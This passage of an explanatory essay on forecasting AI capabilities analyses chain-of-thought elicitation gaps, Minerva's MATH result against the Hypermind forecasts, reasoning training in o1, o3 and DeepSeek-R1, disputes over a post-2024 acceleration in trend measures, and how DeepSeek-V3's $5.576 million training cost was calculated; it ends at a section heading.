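In 2022, PaLM's score on school mathematics ranged from 12.5% to 74.4%, depending on how it was tested. Chain-of-thought prompting showed an elicitation gap of at least 39 points over the plain few-shot score. The gap was at least 56 points when testers also sampled many answers and took the most common.

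Some of Kojima's gains are weaker than they look. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the added sentence raised text-davinci-002 from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima's team asked for the final answer in different words, the plain prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step version did slightly worse, so most of the original gap came from how the answer was requested rather than from reasoning. The gain on GSM8K held up under the same check, with 12.5% for the plain prompt and 40.5% for the step-by-step version. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

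### Why small models gained nothing

Wei's team found that chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with plain prompts. With plain prompts, accuracy on such problems had barely improved as models grew, but with worked steps it stayed low in small models and then rose steeply.

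Writing out the steps can hurt an unreliable model and help a more reliable one. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. It reaches the right answer with probability p⁵, which is 8% when p is 0.6 and 59% when p is 0.9. If the model could get 10% of such problems right by answering directly, writing out the steps would slightly lower its accuracy at p = 0.6 and greatly raise it at p = 0.9. Real errors aren't independent, and a model can sometimes recover from one, but the change from hurting to helping doesn't depend on those details.

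An early experiment used a model too weak to benefit from written reasoning. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introduced a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems for secondary-school students, each with a full written solution. When a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote out its own solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one mistake derailed the text after it, and expected written steps to help once models became more reliable. They were right, but a forecaster in 2021 would have seen a technique that lowered the score.

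In the Chinchilla episode, careless tuning at small scale distorted the slope of the fitted line. With chain-of-thought prompting, even carefully run tests on small models could mislead forecasters about whether the method helps or hurts larger models.

### The MATH forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated by extrapolation that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Their largest GPT-2 had 15 times as many parameters as their smallest and scored 6.9%, which was 1.5 percentage points higher. That is about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size, so reaching 40% at the same rate would take about 26 tenfold increases. A computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics scored roughly 40% on a sample of the problems, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The team took the estimate as a sign that bigger models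 alone would not be enough, and called for new algorithms.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the creators of the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best MATH score at the end of June in each of the next four years, and answered similar questions about MMLU and two computer vision benchmarks. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote that this predicted progress was faster than expected, and that a system solving more than half the problems would be impressive.

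On 30 June 2022 Google published results for Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text. It scored 50.3%, almost exactly the score the forecasters had expected for three years later.

This was a forecasting surprise in the strict sense, because the contest collected probability distributions and the score fell far outside the forecasters' 90% range. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20%. Chinchilla's MMLU score also fell outside the forecasters' 90% range for that test, though the averages Hoffmann's team published don't show this.

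Hypermind's setup may have distorted the forecasts. It capped the standard deviation a forecaster could enter on some questions, which made the distributions too narrow, and its form did not allow a long upper tail. The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 spread over four years, or about $80 a participant and $20 a question. Eli Lifland, a participant who published his predictions, complained about the cap. He later estimated a 90% chance that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have entered any distribution, but he thought the cap might have mattered for MMLU. He writes in *Personal Forecasting Retrospective* that he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round despite missing badly on two questions, because the crowd had missed badly too.

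A second forecast avoided these problems. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group used a tool that put no limits on the shape of the distribution. Minerva's score, reached in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The timing of Minerva's release exaggerates the surprise a little. The paper appeared on the day the 2022 question closed, when the best previously published score was still 6.9%. Had Google waited a day, the question would presumably have closed at 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They would still have been badly wrong a year later, since they expected only 21% by then. When one paper can raise the record by 43 points, the accuracy of a forecast for a particular date depends partly on when papers are published.

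### What made up Minerva's score

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, gave all their models the same prompt, containing four problems with worked solutions. Their results allow a rough breakdown of the jump:

| Stage | MATH score | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result in 2021 (fine-tuned GPT-2) | 6.9% | |
| PaLM 540B, prompted with worked solutions | 8.8% | 1.9 |
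| The same model after further training on mathematical text (Minerva) | 33.6% | 24.8 |
| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 50.3% | 16.7 |

The further training drew on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. Earlier data collection had often stripped out the formulas. The largest Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens, about 3% of what PaLM had already processed, and its score nearly quadrupled. This extra training would barely have shown on a forecaster's chart of training compute. A Minerva with only 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, more than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

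Majority voting works because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Lewkowycz's team sampled 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. They allowed up to 512 tokens per solution, so one problem could use nearly 33,000 tokens, whereas Hendrycks's team had allowed GPT-3 at most 20 per answer. This was an early case of using more inference compute to improve accuracy.

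Training on mathematical text made the largest contribution to Minerva's gains on MATH, and answer sampling also added a lot. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and answer sampling, but for MATH the table doesn't support the claim about prompting, because PaLM was also given the worked examples and scored only 8.8%.

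However, 1.9 points underestimates the contribution of written steps, because the later stages rely on them. Training on derivations helps when the model can write one before answering, and voting needs attempts that take different routes. A direct test would have Minerva answer MATH problems without writing any steps, but the published breakdown doesn't include that result. The nearest comparison is on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where written steps and a vote over 16 attempts together raised the score from 63.9% to 75.0%.

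The pattern on GSM8K was the opposite. Prompting with worked steps raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to about 57%, and mathematical training then added only about two points. Those problems need little beyond everyday language and arithmetic, which PaLM already had, so the prompt could draw the ability out. Competition problems need notation and techniques that PaLM had mostly not learned. Minerva seems to have needed chain-of-thought prompting for most of its 50.3%, but prompting alone would have produced very little of that score. How much of the jump counts as elicitation depends on whether one regards training on 26 billion tokens of mathematics as drawing out an ability or teaching a new one. It probably did some of each.

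None of the three ingredients was available in its later form when the contest closed at the end of September 2021. Nye's scratchpads appeared in late 2021, chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022 and the voting method that spring. Still, a general-purpose model with no special mathematical training would have beaten the forecast. OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz's team gave it the same worked examples.

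### Emergence and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This kind of surprise comes from scaling up models while keeping the method fixed, whereas an elicitation gap leads to a surprise when someone uses a new method on the same model. Chain-of-thought prompting involves both, because the new prompt works only on large models, so people often confuse the two.

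Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most apparent emergence comes from how researchers score tests. Suppose the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, accuracy is p^L, the same expression as for the five-step problem above. As p rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump on a chart. The expected number of correct tokens rises linearly, from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5.

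"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. Adding more test questions showed that small models that had appeared to score zero were slightly better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

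The objection partly applies here. MATH and GSM8K score only the final answer, so a smooth improvement in the reliability of each step would look like a sudden bend in the chain-of-thought curve. A finer measure might have shown small models getting better at written reasoning well before it raised their scores.

But the objection is about changing the metric while a model's outputs stay fixed. The score rose from 17.9% to 56.9% because the outputs changed, while the model and metric stayed the same. A smoother metric would have made scores under the plain prompt easier to extrapolate, but it would have given no information about the effect of a different prompt. The choice of metric doesn't excuse the MATH forecast either. Hypermind asked for probability distributions over accuracy, and forecasters knew how the benchmark awarded points.

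Later work has also narrowed the objection, partly by using continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU starts to improve sharply once pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains under a continuous metric, the probability given to the right choice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that learned addition from different random starting points still fell into separate clusters under a continuous error measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside these models, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

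### A score as a lower bound

If better elicitation can only add to what a model shows, its measured score is a lower bound on its ability, which can be much higher. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 27.6% with one attempt per problem and 43.4% by majority vote. A correct final answer appeared at least once in its 256 attempts for 84.5% of problems, and Lewkowycz's team put the figure at more than 68% after discounting lucky answers. The model could often produce a valid solution, but there was no good way to pick it out from the other attempts.

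A benchmark score can also overstate a model's ability, either because the test questions leaked into its training text or because it reached right answers by bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched for 100 test problems in the mathematical web pages used to train Minerva and found none. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 problems produced no clear drop in accuracy. About 8% of the right answers they read by hand rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. These errors are much smaller than the gap between what a model can do and what a test draws out, but they mean a benchmark score isn't a guaranteed minimum.

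A model's measured score is the score it could get with the best elicitation, minus a gap. Extrapolating measured scores gives the right forecast only if the gap keeps following its past pattern. If someone finds a way to narrow the gap by 39 points, the forecast is immediately 39 points too low, even if the best-elicitation score moved exactly as expected. The 2021 forecasters also faced a gap that was near zero for small models and very large for the biggest, so the plain-prompt curve understated the slope as well as the level.

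Developers have since moved most of this gain into training. Reasoning models, the subject of the next section, write out long solutions without being asked, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helps them little. An early hint of this pattern came from Minerva. Fine-tuning on MATH problems helped PaLM significantly but did not help Minerva, which had already picked up the benefit from its training text. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, which leaves little room to measure further progress. According to *Hurtling Through 2026*, several AI systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

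The gap has since reappeared with scaffolding, the software around a model, such as search tools, memory and code that coordinates several attempts. In a tournament for AI forecasting bots in autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat the same kind of model without scaffolding by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress. That estimate is probably too high, because choosing the five best bots after the tournament favours those that were lucky. The estimated gain is close to the ten-month shift from a fourfold gain in training efficiency, and a forecaster who tested only the model without scaffolding would have missed it.

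## o1 and reasoning training as an input that forecasts left out

Minerva's 50.3% on MATH relied on further training with mathematical text and on 64 attempts at each problem. OpenAI found a way to scale up both kinds of input, and on 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview and published results for a stronger version, o1. Most forecasts based on training budgets had no term for reinforcement learning or for the compute a model uses while answering.

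### Training on checked answers

OpenAI published no recipe. The fullest open account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes taking the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3 and training it on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, which leaves out the far larger cost of V3 itself. The core of the method is a loop:

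1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward r. In simplified form, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each solution with its group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that solutions with a positive A become more probable and the rest less so, with a limit on how far one round can move the model. The loop then starts again with other problems.

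If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, compared with 93% for a model that solves it 15% of the time. The loop therefore works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

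DeepSeek first ran the reinforcement learning loop alone to make R1-Zero. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question qualifying test for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't favour length, and it began to recheck its steps and abandon approaches that weren't working. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable solutions, ran the loop, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected examples and then ran more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME test.

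Unlike chain-of-thought prompting, reasoning training changes the model's parameters, so an approach that the model would have found once in twenty attempts can become its usual one. The gains are also easy to transfer to other models. DeepSeek fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions and got 72.6% on AIME, against 47.0% when it ran reinforcement learning on the smaller model directly.

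### A score with three inputs

Before o1, a forecaster could treat a benchmark score as a function of pretraining plus some noise from prompting. With reasoning models, the score depends on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute, and a developer can increase each separately.

OpenAI's models show how much a forecast based on pretraining alone would miss. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 at nearly equal loss is part of a larger set of Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates. The index in the third column is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and the last column gives the scores from Epoch AI:

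| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4o, had a lower loss and scored about 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI doesn't disclose which of its models were built from which. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that o1 and o3 were built from GPT-4o, but their nearly equal losses are consistent with that. A more refined loss curve would not have helped forecasters predict these gains, because writing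 out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, as Pachocki points out in a post covered by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), Epoch AI judged that additional compute probably improved a model more in reasoning training than in pretraining. If so, two models with the same total training compute could differ considerably in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between the two stages.

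### The results of September and December 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compares the new models with GPT-4o on AIME, on GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, on which experts scored 69.7%) and on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
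| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1258 | 1673 |

On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when voting over 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 samples per problem and picked among them with a learned scoring function. Anyone forecasting "o1's AIME score" would therefore have had to specify an inference budget. Voting over 64 answers also helped the better-trained model more, adding nine points for o1 and four for GPT-4o. On GPQA it added less than one point for o1, so the benefit of extra inference compute also varies by test.

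OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, from the following April, describes a further tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at inference, and claims that reinforcement learning gives better results with more compute, as the company had seen in pretraining.

OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems that Epoch AI had published six weeks earlier, when the best models solved under 2%. The researcher Nathan Lambert called o3 a step change comparable to GPT-4, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his post. The 25% figure needs some discounting. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, though on a newer set of problems and presumably with less inference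 compute.

The other was ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Its creator, François Chollet, reported that o3 scored 75.7% on a cheap setting and 87.5% on one that used 172 times the compute, against 5% for GPT-4o. The expensive setting used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or 57 million a puzzle, whereas Minerva had used at most 33,000 tokens on a problem. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later estimated the cost at $4,500 a task, which puts the cheap setting at about $26. The gain works out at roughly five points per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on most of the public puzzles. The version that went on sale was a different, cheaper model and scored 53% on its medium setting.

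All of these tests have since lost most of their use for measuring frontier models. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had answered every 2025 AIME question correctly and scored above 90% on GPQA. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5% on the original ARC-AGI for $11.64 a task, almost 390 times less than o3's estimated cost a year earlier. An OpenAI system had also solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

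### What people expected in 2024

The results arrived while much of the press was reporting a slowdown. In November 2024 Bloomberg and The Information wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's internal hopes and that the timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. The Information wrote about OpenAI's Orion. Understanding AI inferred that the new models probably weren't dramatically better, since the companies would otherwise have sold them at a high price. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that all three companies were moving effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and multi-step inference.

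On pretraining, these reports were half right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its ECI of 137.6 was two points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, so those models were still improving at about the same pace as before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's later loss figures as the first confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stalled. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training. Both readings can be true, since larger models did predict text better, as GPT-4.5 showed, but OpenAI mostly chose to spend on something else.

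Readers who concluded from reports of disappointing pretraining that AI progress was slowing overlooked reasoning training, even though o1-preview was already on sale. That autumn, the mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the hardest FrontierMath problems and expected AI to be unable to solve them for "several years at least". o3's 25% score doesn't refute his estimate, because the easiest quarter of the benchmark is closer to olympiad level and he was discussing much harder problems. It is still a fair sample of expert opinion, and the 2026 results came sooner than it suggested.

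Others expected something like o1. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), published three months before o1's release, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that models could use only a few hundred tokens of thought coherently, and that teaching them to use millions would be equivalent to several orders of magnitude more compute. He gave no date or score for any benchmark.

### How foreseeable the step was

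The parts of the method had been public for years. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions per problem and trained a second model to pick the best, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that for programs that play Hex, ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more search compute at inference. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described most of the training loop. They had a model write reasoning for many questions, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process.

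Reuters had also reported on the project. In November 2023 it wrote that OpenAI staff had written to the board about Q*, a system that could solve some mathematics problems. In July 2024 it described a successor, Strawberry, as a way of training models after pretraining so that they could plan and reason, and compared the method to STaR.

An attentive forecaster in mid-2024 could have given a good chance to OpenAI releasing a reasoning model within the year, but the size of the gain was much harder to guess. STaR's model had 6 billion parameters and solved only about 11% of GSM8K after its training. A weak model gains little from the training loop because most of its groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce. As with GPT-2 on MATH, the early small-scale evidence suggested that the technique was minor. The literature was also misleading about which variant would work. DeepSeek tried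 a tree search over partial solutions and a model that graded each intermediate step, but gave up on both because checking only the final answer worked better.

It is hard to settle whether o1 was strictly a surprise, because nobody seems to have recorded a probability distribution for its benchmarks. A rough substitute is the 90% prediction interval that Epoch AI draws around its ECI trend line for non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024 that interval ran from about 127 to 138, and the first reasoning models, o1-mini at 136.6 and o1-preview at 135.8, were inside it, near the top. By mid-December the upper end had reached about 139, and the full o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI fitted the line afterwards and included some later models, so no forecaster had this distribution at the time. Still, it suggests that someone extrapolating the trend had reason to be impressed in September, and that by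 December the trend no longer fitted.

### The break in the trend

The best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Scores also jumped when o1-mini came out. On that day, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at about 132.6, a gap of nearly five points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

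These are straight-line fits to 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning records, and the sorting is crude. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster line also reflects every other improvement of 2025 and 2026.

Epoch AI ran a more careful test in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to only the early data, predicted the later results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It then compared the curves' errors over the next six months. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The pair of lines did best across these three measures, with a one-off jump followed by a rate two to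 three times faster. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves did almost as well.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, and a single straight line fit it best. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. The test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, finds that time horizons doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, without speeding up. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best. The speed-up may be much smaller in work that is hard to check.

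METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, it historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. These figures depend on the test suite. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, a change of about a fifth without any new model. Part of the change came from re-estimating old models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the old and new figures statistically compatible.

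The date of the break is also disputed. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put it in April 2024, with ECI scores rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 a year after. It placed METR's break in October. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that the faster METR trend began around February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several non-reasoning models were already following it. If that is right, reasoning training can't be the whole cause.

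The speedup may be dated early partly because of how the trend lines were fitted. A common method forces the slow and fast lines to meet at a corner. If progress jumped in September 2024, this method has to start the fast line earlier to absorb the jump. If Epoch AI's two separate ECI lines are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024, about seven months before o1-preview, although nothing on either line happened then. This explains the ECI date better than it explains why non-reasoning models are on METR's faster trend.

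The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with much more inference compute than standard tests allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes both the models' measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. With inference compute as a third input, a trend line describes progress at one inference budget, and a different budget can give a different slope.

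### A one-off gain or a faster rate

During 2025 several analysts argued that the acceleration would end soon. Companies had used so little compute for reasoning training in 2024 that developers could multiply it cheaply, and OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3 took only a few months. The analysts assumed that scores rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase produces a similar gain. But once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget, roughly fivefold a year. The analysts therefore expected progress to return to its earlier rate, with models staying a fixed distance ahead of the old trend.

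Epoch AI's Josh You (2025) made a version of this case in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, and thought the growth of reasoning training might converge with that of overall compute as early as 2026. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more pessimistic. Ord notes that developers scaled pretraining a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but only another tenfold, with GPT-4.5, before turning to reinforcement learning. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain. He argues that the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning was feasible because it started from almost nothing, and that a second is not.

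The low starting point is the best-supported premise. By July 2025, xAI was presenting Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The premise about logarithmic returns also fits OpenAI's charts, and Grok 4 illustrates how weak the returns can be. Its ECI was 146.9, level with o3, which had come out three months earlier.

The inference from this to a slowdown is weaker, because it assumes that the training method stays the same. Suppose reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months until it matched pretraining compute, then fivefold a year. Its growth would fall from three orders of magnitude a year to 0.7. If scores depended only on reinforcement learning compute, progress from this source would become more than four times slower. But developers can also improve the reward checks, widen the range of problems and waste fewer samples,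 all of which increase capability for the same compute. Forecasters who predicted the slowdown from compute alone were again assuming a fixed method, even though o1 had just upset that assumption.

Ord also argues that most of the gain comes from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every answer. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader's comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks has been doubling faster than the time horizon. A later Redwood analysis concluded that models had not gained ability by becoming less affordable. Prices on ARC-AGI point the same way, as a 90% score was very expensive in December 2024 but cost less than $12 a task a year later.

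The ECI records allow a check on the predicted slowdown:

| From | To | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 23 |
| o1 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7.4 | 15 |

Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the rates over a few months are rough. Still, the dip in the second row explains the mood of summer 2025. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of about eight hours was possible by that August, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Greenblatt wrote that 2025 had brought no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

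The slowdown did not appear. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. With GPT-5's figure raised by 55% to match the new test suite, the horizon had doubled about every 100 days, faster than Greenblatt's 135 days. The 12-hour estimate also upset a more aggressive forecast, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That forecast started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised it to a median of 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. In February the best model was most of the way to 15 hours. Later measurements are less exact because even the enlarged suite is nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities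 are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and was becoming harder to measure.

The 2026 figures can't show whether reasoning training alone sustained the pace, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in February, the break that Cotra and Denain measured. The period before that is a cleaner test. From September 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved apart from GPT-4.5, yet the ECI record rose from 136.6 to 155.1, almost 15 points a year. That rise lasted too long to be a single quick gain from a low base. Reinforcement learning may still have slowed in 2026, with better pretraining making up the difference.

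Individual companies' scores make that possibility more plausible. OpenAI's best ECI score rose about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the GPT-4o of August 2024, jumped more than 7 points with o1-mini five weeks later, and rose about 14 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's progress sped up later. Its best score rose about 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a period that includes its first reasoning model, and about 21 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5. The two companies' speedups came roughly a year apart, which is odd if the arrival of reasoning training caused both. OpenAI also set 10 of the 13 records on the reasoning line, so the frontier trend mostly reflects one company's progress until Anthropic took the lead in June 2026. A steady 14 points a year could be one lasting change in the rate of progress, or several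 temporary gains at different companies that happened to follow one another closely.

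## DeepSeek-V3 and what a reported training cost measures

DeepSeek-V3 upset people's ideas of what compute costs, whereas the earlier episodes upset forecasts of what a given amount of compute could achieve. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023, released the model in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. The model scored about as well as GPT-4o on many benchmarks. A month later, many investors and officials took the figure as proof that advanced AI needed far less money than they had assumed.

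### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek counted GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor (GPU) working for one hour, and multiplied them by a price. Its processors were Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. The price was an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours for each stage:

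| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The cluster had 2,048 chips, so pretraining took about 54 days. The $2 hourly rate is a convention rather than the price DeepSeek paid, because the company mostly runs its own data centres. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips, which would put the total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

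Some readers suspected DeepSeek of understating the hours. Epoch AI checked them with the 6ND formula from the Chinchilla work, counting only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses on each token. This gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which means the H800s ran at about 23% of their peak speed over the reported hours. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the hours were, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below the reported number. Both checks depend on DeepSeek's token count, which outsiders can't verify, but they show that the reported hours don't need an unusual explanation.

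### What the figure leaves out

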